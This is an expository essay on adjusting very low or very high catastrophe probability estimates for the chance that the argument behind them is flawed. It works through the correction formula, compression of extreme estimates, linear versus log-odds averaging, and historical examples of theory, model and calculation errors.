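# Allowing for flawed arguments when estimating the probability of catastrophe

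## Why an estimate that rests on an argument is incomplete

Some catastrophes have never happened, or have happened too rarely for their past frequency to show how likely they are. Researchers instead start from a theory, model the specific case, and calculate a probability. Physicists have done this for accidents at particle accelerators, and others have tried it for nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). The estimate is only as reliable as the theory, model and calculation behind it. Allowing for mistakes in these barely changes some estimates but raises others a thousandfold.

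*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) introduces the problem with an imaginary report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues call it naïve for a reader to simply adopt that figure, because the people who wrote the report are fallible and their argument may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. One in a billion is tiny next to ordinary rates of human error. Among a billion arguments that all looked watertight, we would expect many to have hidden flaws. So the chance that this argument is flawed is probably much larger than one in a billion, and the reader's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe may have to be noticeably higher than the report's.

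An estimate that rests on an argument gives the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Analysts can include some of their own fallibility in the calculation. If one step looks shaky, they can estimate the chance that it fails, or add a second line of reasoning that reaches the same result without it. But the enlarged argument might also contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for that would take a further argument at a higher level, which might itself be wrong. At some point, somebody has to judge how far to trust the reasoning without relying on another argument of the same kind.

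*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the same premise, that no model can supply the probability that it is wrong, or the size of the risk if it is. The paper concludes that anyone who allows for such error ends up with a guess, and that governments should not base policy on that guess. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values cannot be obtained, but think crude ones are enough to change how a reader treats a figure like one in a billion. They seem right about that limited purpose, because a reader can see that the chance of a flaw is far greater than one in a billion without knowing whether it is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

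The problem is clearest when someone concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, because they have shown at most that it is impossible if everything they currently believe is correct. Some forecasters nevertheless give a probability of zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) examines forecasts from a 2022 exercise involving subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. Ten of 161 participants put the chance of human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did so for AI. Some may have meant only that the chance was too small to bother with, but a literal zero leaves no room for the possibility that they overlooked something.

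### Degrees of belief, conditional probability and log-odds

Probability has two common meanings, which Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) set out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* before reviewing 67 published claims about how likely various catastrophes are. For a frequentist, a probability reflects how often something happens over many repetitions, as when a coin lands heads in about half of a long run of tosses. For a Bayesian, it is a degree of belief, or how strongly somebody expects something given what they know. In an example from the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, someone who gives a meeting a 50% chance of being a waste of time is expressing how confident they feel, given the agenda and who is coming. Bayesian probabilities have to be consistent with one another, and Beard and colleagues add that people who state them should give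 their reasons so that others can challenge them.

The chance that an argument is flawed makes most sense as a degree of belief. A particular argument either has a serious flaw or does not, and we cannot repeat it to measure how often it fails.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. A traveller may have a 95% chance of catching a connecting train if the first train is on time, and almost none if it is late. To work out their overall chance of catching the connection, the traveller also needs to know how likely the first train is to be late.

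The report on the catastrophe is in the same position. Let X mean "the catastrophe occurs" and A mean "the argument is sound". The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X given A. This is the *stated estimate*, or p. The reader wants P(X), the probability of catastrophe without assuming that the argument is sound. Calculating P(X) from p takes two more numbers. The *flaw probability* is the chance that the argument contains an error serious enough to void its estimate, and the *fallback probability* is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The *corrected estimate* is the value of P(X) that allows for both.

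Odds express a probability as the ratio p/(1−p), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is useful because extreme probabilities are hard to tell apart as percentages. One in a thousand and one in a billion both look like zero on a scale from 0 to 100%, although the first is a million times the second. With logarithms to base ten, their log-odds are about −3 and −9. Even odds are at 0, and a probability of 999 in 1,000 is at about +3, as far above even odds as 1 in 1,000 is below. Each step of one unit multiplies or divides the odds by ten. A probability of exactly zero would be infinitely far down the scale, so no finite amount of evidence could raise it.

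Ignoring a small additional probability is usually harmless. Ord and colleagues remark that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not warrant further thought. But the same additional chance of a billion deaths does, because it amounts to an expected loss of a thousand lives.

### Estimates from records and estimates from arguments

An insurer prices a driver's risk using a *frequency-based estimate*, which is based on past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which is good enough for an insurance company.

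A few catastrophe estimates rest on a record of past outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. Nobody has such a record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so researchers rely on judgement, or break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. Beard and colleagues describe estimates of the second kind for a pandemic that starts with laboratory research on modified influenza viruses. Two groups of researchers each multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of thousands.

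Frequency-based estimates also rest on arguments, though these are usually shorter and can be checked against a record. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen, so their estimates depend on an assumed relation between size and frequency as well as on a count. The figure from the *Homo* record applies to the present only if modern humanity is about as robust as its ancestors were, and ÓhÉigeartaigh passes on a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has fragilities of its own.

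For questions at the other extreme, ignorance outweighs randomness. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines that somebody has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, they might reasonably answer one in three, but they know only that the die has between one and four stars. Lohn thinks that AI risk is mostly a matter of unseen faces, and wants policymakers to ask experts for the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe as well as a probability. In the die example, one in three is the right answer if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, and somebody who has not seen them has to decide how much to rely on that assumption.

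### What counts as a flaw

Nearly every scientific argument simplifies something, so if each simplification counted as a flaw, almost no argument would be sound. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether the theory and the model behind an estimate are *adequate*, meaning that they predict the relevant features of the system as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics, though not strictly correct, is adequate for many purposes but clearly inadequate for calculating the orbitals of electrons. A climate model that yields only global averages of temperature and rainfall may be adequate for some purposes but inadequate for judging the well-being of future generations, which depends on local changes.

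By this standard, an error that changes an estimate from two in a billion to one in a billion is hardly a flaw, because no sensible decision would depend on the difference. An error that understates the probability by a factor of a million is a flaw because it could change a decision.

The conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true. If an engineer certifies a sound bridge using a wrong calculation, the bridge stays up, but the certificate is no longer a reason to drive over it. The argument for the safety of a particle accelerator in the United States also had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and repaired after the accelerator had been running for five years. The repaired argument still put the risk extremely low. A reader who learns that a *safety argument*, an argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely, has failed loses their reason for the very low number but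 doesn't learn that the danger is real. They need some other basis for an estimate, which is why the fallback probability matters as much as the flaw probability.

### Origin of the idea

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg wrote *Probing the improbable* at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and released it as a preprint in 2008. Critics were then asking whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, and the paper uses the arguments for the collider's safety as its test case. The *Journal of Risk Research* published the final version in 2010.

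The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the point with an election in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its election forecasts, builds a model from polls and demographic data that gives the incumbent a chance of winning of more than 999,999,999 in a billion, and the reader knows nothing else about the election. Alexander's own confidence in the incumbent would be "significantly less" than the model's figure. The modellers may have misunderstood how voters behave, or a programmer may have left a bug in the code. Such errors happen far more often than once in a billion models, so they account for most of the incumbent's real chance of losing, and the unlikely upset that the model allows for accounts for very little.

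Alexander's post distinguishes confidence inside an argument from confidence outside it. Confidence inside the argument is the probability that the reasoning yields, while confidence outside it is the probability a person should hold after also considering whether the reasoning is any good. The two can differ even if the person hasn't found a particular mistake, because arguments of this kind sometimes go wrong.

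On the base-ten log-odds scale, the one-in-a-billion report's figure is −9 and the figure from the model in Alexander's election example is +9. Doubt about the report raises the probability of catastrophe, while doubt about the model lowers the probability that the incumbent wins. Doubt also lowers the probability given by a *danger argument*, an argument that a catastrophe is likely. If somebody argues that a disaster is 99.9% certain, the possibility of a mistake in the argument is a reason to lower that figure. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry and explain that their paper leaves it out only because they chose to examine arguments for safety.

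### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Researchers who publish these probabilities do not all define "global catastrophe" the same way. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, uses a version of the second, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths.

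Extinction is a much higher bar, because virtually everyone has to die, in every environment where people live, and any survivors must be unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. By one estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, as smoke in the upper atmosphere blocked sunlight and harvests failed. He still judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A person could therefore consistently think a nuclear catastrophe fairly likely and nuclear extinction very unlikely.

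*Existential catastrophe* is a broader term than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that it also covers similarly bad outcomes that people survive, such as a fall back to subsistence from which advanced civilisation never recovers, or a totalitarian regime taking permanent control of the world. It covers only early extinction, because physics makes extinction inevitable in the very distant future. On the definition that Greaves comes close to endorsing, an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future. Two people who agree on every fact about a possible future could still disagree about whether it qualifies because they value different things, and there is less room for such disagreement when counting deaths.

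The figures depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 tournament the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction.

The period also matters, because an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 is roughly 1 in 8,700 over a century. The fallback probability therefore has to cover the same outcome and period as the estimate it corrects. Combining a stated estimate for extinction this year with a fallback probability for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 would not give the probability of any event.

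## The formula and how it moves very low and very high figures

In the train example, suppose the first train is on time for 80 of every 100 journeys. The traveller makes the connection on 95% of those, or about 76, and on almost none of the other 20, so the overall chance is about 76%.

The probability of a catastrophe works the same way. Either the argument about it is sound (A) or it is not (written ¬A), and it can't be both. If the catastrophe X happens, it happens in one of those two cases, so P(X) is the chance of "sound argument and catastrophe" plus the chance of "flawed argument and catastrophe". The chance of "sound argument and catastrophe" is P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, multiplied by P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if it is. Doing the same for the flawed case gives the equation that Ord and colleagues use:

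P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

Write f for the flaw probability P(¬A) and b for the fallback probability P(X|¬A). The chance that the argument is sound is then 1−f, and with p as the stated estimate the equation becomes

P(X) = (1−f)p + fb

Ord and colleagues also draw this as a square with sides of length one. If the argument were certain to be sound, a black area of size p would represent the catastrophe and the white remainder safety. To allow for a flaw, they squeeze that picture into a strip of width 1−f. They colour the remaining strip, of width f, grey because nobody knows how much of it should be black. Choosing a fallback probability b means painting a share b of the grey strip black, which makes the total black area (1−f)p + fb.

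### From one in a billion to one in a million

In the example of the imaginary report, the stated estimate is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, so they put the flaw probability at one in a thousand. They also suppose that the catastrophe would be highly unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and put the fallback probability at one in a thousand too. The formula gives

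P(X) = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the stated estimate. The probability is this high even for a reader who is 99.9% sure that the argument is right and 99.9% sure that nothing terrible will happen if it is wrong.

Almost all of the result comes from the product fb. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed rather than sound. Lowering the report's stated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore leave the corrected estimate at about one in a million.

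The corrected estimate is only as precise as f and b. It would be about one in 100,000 if the flaw probability were one in a hundred, and about one in ten million if it were one in 10,000. These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but even the lower one is a hundred times the report's figure.

### How far the correction can go

Subtracting p from both sides of the formula gives the size of the change:

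P(X) − p = f(b − p)

The corrected estimate therefore always lies between the stated estimate p and the fallback probability b, a fraction f of the way from p to b. Since p and b can't differ by more than 1, the correction can't change the estimate by more than f. If an argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, allowing for that chance changes its estimate by at most one percentage point.

For given values of f and b, P(X) also has a minimum and a maximum. If an argument concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, its stated estimate is zero and P(X) = fb. If it concludes that the catastrophe is certain, its estimate is 1 and P(X) = 1 − f + fb, or 1 − f(1 − b). An argument can move a reader's probability outside these limits only if it also changes their mind about f or b.

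When p is below fb/(1−f), the possibility of a flaw contributes more to the corrected estimate than the stated estimate does, because fb is greater than (1−f)p. The result then depends mainly on how much the reader trusts the argument and how likely they would think the catastrophe was without it.

Larger values of f and b make these effects easier to see. If an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the fallback probability is 5%, the floor is 0.5%, the ceiling is 90.5%, and the threshold is about 0.56%. These values of f and b are illustrative, and a thoroughly checked argument might deserve a much smaller f. The table also shows the base-ten log-odds.

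| Stated estimate (p) | Corrected estimate, P(X) | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.5% | −9.0 | −2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 0.509% | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 1.4% | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| 5% | 5% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 0 | −0.1 |
| 99% | 89.6% | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 999,999,999 in a billion | 90.5% | +9.0 | +1.0 |

The stated estimates span 18 units of log-odds, and the corrected ones span a little over three. This narrowing, called *compression*, is severe at the two ends and slight in the middle, where stated estimates of 1% and 50% are still clearly different after correction.

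The correction can nearly erase a large difference between stated probabilities. One risk in the table has a stated probability of one in a billion, and another has a stated probability of one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as high. After the correction, the two are within 2% of each other, so the stated figures would be almost no help to someone deciding which of these risks to work on.

The order of the two risks can reverse if the argument for the higher figure is more reliable. Suppose the one-in-10,000 figure comes from an argument with only a 1% chance of being flawed, and the fallback probability is still 5%. The corrected estimate for that risk is about 0.06%. The corrected estimate for the one-in-a-billion risk, whose argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, stays at 0.5%, about eight times as high.

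Moderate estimates need much less attention. Ord and colleagues say that a small error term might make the difference between 10% and 10.001%, which hardly matters, while the same addition to 0.001% would double it. Their illustration counts only the added term fb. The full formula also multiplies p by 1−f, so an estimate of 10% would fall slightly if the fallback probability were lower than 10%, but the proportional change would still be small.

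### Arguments that a catastrophe is nearly certain

The chance of avoiding the catastrophe follows a formula of the same form:

1 − P(X) = (1−f)(1−p) + f(1−b)

Here 1−p is the chance of survival if the argument is sound, and 1−b is the chance of survival if it is flawed. An argument might imply that the chance of catastrophe is 999,999,999 in a billion, which leaves a one in a billion chance of survival. With f at 10% and b at 5%, the corrected chance of survival is 9.5%, about 95 million times as high. The chance of catastrophe falls by less than a tenth, from near certainty to 90.5%.

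The same thing happens in Scott Alexander's election example, where a model gives the incumbent a 99.9999999% chance of winning. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the election is a coin toss, the incumbent's chance of winning falls to about 99.5% and the chance of losing rises from one in a billion to about one in 200.

The estimates at the two ends of the table move by different amounts because a fallback probability of 5% is much closer to zero than to one. The estimate from the most extreme danger argument falls by 9.5 percentage points, while the one from the most extreme safety argument rises by only half a point. With a fallback probability of 50%, the two would move equally far, to 95% and 5%. The correction applies the same rule to both kinds of argument, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely by default will discount danger arguments by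 more percentage points.

Whether a catastrophe is 90.5% likely or almost certain makes little difference to many decisions, since either figure would justify very costly precautions, but it does matter for desperate measures. A drastic plan might give humanity a 5% chance of survival whether or not the danger argument is sound. Somebody who believes that the chance is otherwise one in a billion would see the plan as an enormous improvement. But if the chance without the plan is really 9.5%, the plan nearly halves humanity's chance of survival.

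### Does doubt only widen the uncertainty?

One objection is that doubt about an argument should make its estimate less certain, but not higher. A mistake could have led the report to overstate the risk as easily as understate it, so a reader who suspects one should consider a wider range of probabilities but has no reason to move the middle of that range.

Ord and colleagues accept that this objection would succeed for arbitrary examples. If the stated estimate is 5% and the reader has no idea whether the fallback probability is higher or lower, they can't tell which way to adjust. An estimate of one in a billion is different because practically any other value is higher. Correcting a mistake can lower that estimate by one in a billion at most, but could raise it to anything up to 100%.

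Statisticians have a version of the formula that doesn't require choosing a fallback probability. The *ε-contamination model*, which appears in *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013), gives the distribution p a weight of 1−ε and another distribution, q, the remaining weight ε. Here ε corresponds to f. If q can be any distribution, the result is a range of probabilities. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) gives its limits as (1−ε)p and (1−ε)p + ε.

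For a stated estimate of one in a billion and a flaw probability of 10%, the range runs from 0.9 in a billion to just over 10%. This widens the uncertainty, as the objection requires, but almost entirely upward. The bottom of the range is a ten-billionth below the stated estimate, while the top is ten percentage points above it. A reader who needs a single number, perhaps to compare this risk with another, must choose one from that range, and almost every number in it is higher than one in a billion.

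The argument also doesn't depend on most flaws being dangerous. Suppose that 99 out of 100 such flaws are harmless, with a true probability of catastrophe of zero, and that the hundredth hides a 10% risk. The fallback probability is the average across these cases, which is 0.1%, the value in Ord and colleagues' example. With their flaw probability of one in a thousand, the corrected estimate is again about one in a million. The harmless flaws can't cancel out the dangerous one, because a probability can't be negative.

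A similar imbalance appears when the model is right but one of the numbers in it is uncertain. Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, objects to the common practice of calculating a probability from the average value of the uncertain number. He recommends calculating the probability for each possible value and averaging the results, weighted by how likely each value is. For rare events, this usually gives a higher probability.

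Suppose a sea wall fails if the water rises more than five metres above its average level, and water levels follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the level varies, is one metre, the chance of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million. Now suppose the engineers may have got the standard deviation wrong, and it is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 metres. At 0.8 metres, the chance of failure is about 1 in 5 billion, and at 1.2 metres it is about 1 in 65,000. The average is about 1 in 130,000, some 27 times the original estimate. The two possible errors are equally large and equally likely, but the higher standard deviation raises the chance of failure far more than the lower one reduces it.

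Taleb's main result is about power laws, in which the chance of an event larger than some size falls as a fixed power of that size. This power, the exponent, is often hard to estimate. He shows that for sufficiently large events, the lowest exponent that might be correct determines how fast the probability falls, however unlikely that exponent is. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance to an exponent of 3 and a 10% chance to an exponent of 2. The probability of an event at least a thousand times the minimum size is one in a billion if the exponent is 3 and one in a million if it is 2. The weighted average is about one in ten million, and 99% of it comes from the less likely exponent. The correction for a flawed argument gives the same result when the stated estimate is 10⁻⁹, the flaw probability is 10% and the fallback probability is 10⁻⁶.

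The objection still applies when the fallback probability could plausibly be lower than the stated estimate. Suppose someone assumes that a physical process exists and calculates a one-in-10,000 chance that it causes a disaster. If the process does not exist, the true risk may be far below one in 10,000. Whether doubt should raise the estimate then depends on how likely that flaw is compared with flaws that would make the risk higher.

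### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The formula takes an average of two probabilities, p and b, with weights of 1−f and f. This is *linear averaging*. People who combine forecasts often use *log-odds averaging* instead. They convert each probability to log-odds, take the weighted average of those, and convert the result back to a probability. For two probabilities x₁ and x₂ with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the combined probability x satisfies

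log(x/(1−x)) = w₁ log(x₁/(1−x₁)) + w₂ log(x₂/(1−x₂))

The two methods give similar answers when the probabilities are similar. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post comparing them, uses the example of one expert who gives an event a 1% chance and another who gives it 10%. With equal weights, the linear average is 5.5% and the log-odds average is about 3.2%.

Linear averaging and log-odds averaging give very different answers when one of the probabilities is tiny. If a stated estimate of 10⁻⁹ has a weight of 0.9 and a fallback probability of 5% has a weight of 0.1, the linear average is 0.5%. The base-ten log-odds are −9 and about −1.28, so their weighted average is about −8.23, which corresponds to a probability of about 6 in a billion. The linear average is more than 800,000 times as high, and somebody who used log-odds would conclude that a 10% chance of a flaw hardly mattered.

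A simple lottery shows which answer is right. Nine envelopes each contain a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and a tenth contains a ticket with a 5% chance. A player who picks an envelope at random has a one-in-ten chance of getting the 5% ticket, so their overall chance of winning is about 0.5%. A casino that set the prize as if the chance were 6 in a billion would soon go bankrupt.

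Linear averaging is correct here because exactly one of the cases is true. An argument is either sound or flawed, just as the player holds either the good ticket or a bad one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives essentially the same condition for using the linear average, which is that somebody believes one of several models is roughly right but doesn't know which. Once the reader has settled on f, b and p, the rules of probability determine how to combine them.

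Log-odds averaging would also reward overconfidence. With a weight of 0.9 on the stated estimate, each tenfold reduction in that estimate would cut the result by a factor of about eight. An author could make the combined figure as low as they liked by claiming a more extreme probability, even though the reader still thought the argument had a 10% chance of being flawed. If the author claimed the catastrophe was impossible, the log-odds would be infinitely negative and the result would be zero, even for a reader who was 99% sure the argument was wrong.

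Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when there are several possible outcomes. In an example from the same post, exactly one of three events must occur, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds for each event separately gives each a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. The linear averages are one third each and add up to 100%.

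Rescaling the results so that they add up to 100% can make the combined probability of an event depend on how the other outcomes are divided. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) illustrates this with a weather forecast. Two forecasters each give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", the combined chance of no rain is 50%. If rain is divided into heavy and light, the combined chance of no rain rises slightly above 50%, although both forecasters still say 50%. An estimate of catastrophe could likewise change merely because two kinds of catastrophe were listed separately. Linear averaging avoids this because the result for an event depends only on the probabilities given to that event.

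### When log-odds averaging works better

Log-odds averaging is useful for combining the opinions of people who know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming and combining beliefs, gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a 0.04% chance and each of the others 49.98%. Another expert looks under the second bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and each of the others 49.98%. Anyone who hears both reports should be nearly sure that the monster is under the third bed. Linear averaging gives the third bed only 49.98%, while log-odds averaging gives it about 94.6%.

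It works because both experts' low numbers are based on real evidence, and both can be right at once. The stated estimate and the fallback probability can't both apply, because the fallback is what the reader would believe if the argument's evidence turned out to be worthless. The fallback figure of 5% also doesn't come from a separate investigation.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also reports that averaging log-odds typically does better than linear averaging when combining forecasts on real-world data. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of how linear averaging can go wrong. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear average is about 1%, which would make cheap tickets look like a very good investment. But this result comes from weighting everyone equally, which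 implies a 10% chance that the tenth person is right. Anyone who knows how lotteries work would give that person far less weight, and the linear average would then be reasonable.

Dietrich and List go further in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. They hold that linear averaging of different people's opinions may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. Whether or not they are right about groups, the correction involves only one person's beliefs about two cases. Its weights are the reader's own probabilities that the argument is sound or flawed, rather than shares chosen to give each participant an equal say.

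If a group averages its members' probabilities linearly and keeps the same weights throughout, its answer can depend on whether it averages before or after the members take account of new evidence. This seems like a defect, but Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the weights should stay the same. In their example, two people disagree about whether a horse won yesterday's race, and a newspaper reports that it did. The person who thought it had won now deserves more weight in judging today's race. The order makes no difference if each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they had given to the evidence.

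The flaw probability should change in the same way. Suppose a prediction based on a safety argument is certain to come true if the argument is sound and has a 50% chance if it is flawed. If researchers test the prediction and it comes true, a flaw probability of 10% should fall to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If the fallback probability remains 5%, the corrected estimate for the one-in-a-billion risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.26%.

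The same estimate can therefore use both kinds of averaging. If several forecasters have studied different evidence about a catastrophe, an analyst might average their log-odds and use the result as the stated estimate p. The analyst then still has to use a linear average to allow for the chance that the forecasters all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

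## Estimating the chance that an argument is flawed

An analyst can estimate the flaw probability f by looking for places where the argument might fail and by checking how often similar work has turned out to contain serious mistakes.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish doubt about a model from doubt about its parameters, the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues consider this distinction too crude, because the background theory might also be wrong and someone might make a mistake in the calculations. They instead divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations.

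Suppose astronomers want to know whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. They start with a general theory of gravity, either Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. Their model applies the theory to this asteroid, using its position, velocity and mass, and they have to decide whether to include the pull of other planets. They then calculate the probability of an impact. A mistake in the theory of gravity would be a *theory error*, leaving out a planet whose pull significantly affects the asteroid's path would be a *model error*, and misplacing a decimal point would be a *calculation error*.

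Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. The argument is sound only if all three are true, and Ord and colleagues write the chance of that as

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

P(M|T) is the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is. It has to be conditional because a model that rests on a wrong theory will probably be wrong too. If an analyst puts the three terms at 99%, 95% and 98%, P(A) is about 92% and the chance of a flaw is about 8%. Most of that 8% comes from the model, so the analyst would gain most by checking the model again.

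The last term is not conditional, because Ord and colleagues assume that the calculations are equally likely to be correct whether or not the theory and model are adequate. But the same causes can produce both modelling and calculation errors. A team in a hurry may choose a poor model and also make mistakes in the calculations, and a complicated model gives people more chances to do both. People also tend to recheck a surprising answer and accept one they expected, so a calculation error may go unnoticed when a bad model gives the expected answer.

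If errors cluster like this, the formula overestimates f, the probability of a flaw. The chance that at least one of two things goes wrong can't be lower than the larger of their separate chances or higher than their sum. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an error in the theory or model and a 5% chance of an error in the calculations. The formula gives 9.75%, and the true figure must lie between 5% and 10%. Assuming independence can therefore make f about twice as high as it should be, which is a small error compared with how far the analyst may have misjudged P(M|T).

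### Kelvin, Castle Bravo and a lost spacecraft

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age from its temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat. He got 20 to 40 million years, while the modern figure is about 4.5 billion. Nobody in Kelvin's day knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside, so Ord and colleagues count his mistake as a theory error. They add that the same omission today would be a model error, because physicists now know about radioactivity.

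In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out another weakness in the model, which assumed that the Earth's deep interior conducted heat no better than surface rock. If heat moved more easily at depth, the Earth could be far older. An argument can have more than one serious flaw, so finding one doesn't show that the rest is sound.

The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, is an example of a model error. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers treated lithium-7 as essentially inert, but it also reacted and supplied much of the energy. They understood the relevant nuclear physics but had left this process out of their model. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

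The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, adds that Castle Romeo, a later test of a different bomb, also exploded with about three times the predicted force because the prediction relied on the same false assumption. Both predictions came from expert physicists who knew that a mistake could kill people.

Calculation errors can be much more mundane. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin produced figures in Imperial units, while NASA's software expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues blame such mistakes partly on the division of labour in science, where different groups, sometimes in different countries, each do part of a calculation. They also describe a bug in a common search procedure that remained in the standard libraries of the programming language Java for nine years. Ordinary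 use did not reveal it because it affected only very large lists. Software for estimating catastrophic risks may have the same problem, since people run it on extreme cases that they can't easily check against experience.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

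### How small error rates add up

If each step in an argument has a small chance ε of containing a fatal error, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that an argument of n steps contains at least one is

1 − (1−ε)ⁿ

For small values this is roughly n times ε.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
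| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |

Ord and colleagues apply the top row to a 30-step (approximately) safety argument for a particle accelerator. Even if people made only one error in 10,000 steps, which would be an excellent record, the chance of a flaw would be far higher than any stated risk of one in a billion.

The table assumes that an error in any step would invalidate the conclusion. In practice many errors are harmless. If people make a mistake in one step out of 1,000 but only one mistake in 20 changes the conclusion, the rate to use is one in 20,000, and a 100-step argument has a 0.5% chance of failing instead of 9.5%. So using a measured error rate requires knowing what fraction of the errors would have changed the conclusion.

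### Retractions, drug doses and statistics

Ord and colleagues begin with retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper. Researchers who searched MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers. Because papers in leading journals are read more closely, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate what the retraction rate would be if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones. They estimated between 0.1% and 1%, at least 15 times the raw rate. Another study attributed 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 to honest mistakes and many of the others to misconduct.

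A paper is retracted only if somebody notices a serious problem and the journal acts on it, so the retraction rate is a lower bound on the frequency of serious flaws. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, explains that people in his field often know about mistakes that nobody has corrected in public. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. He had also long wondered about a calculation in one of his own papers, published in 2023, and an AI model found a mistake in the proof.

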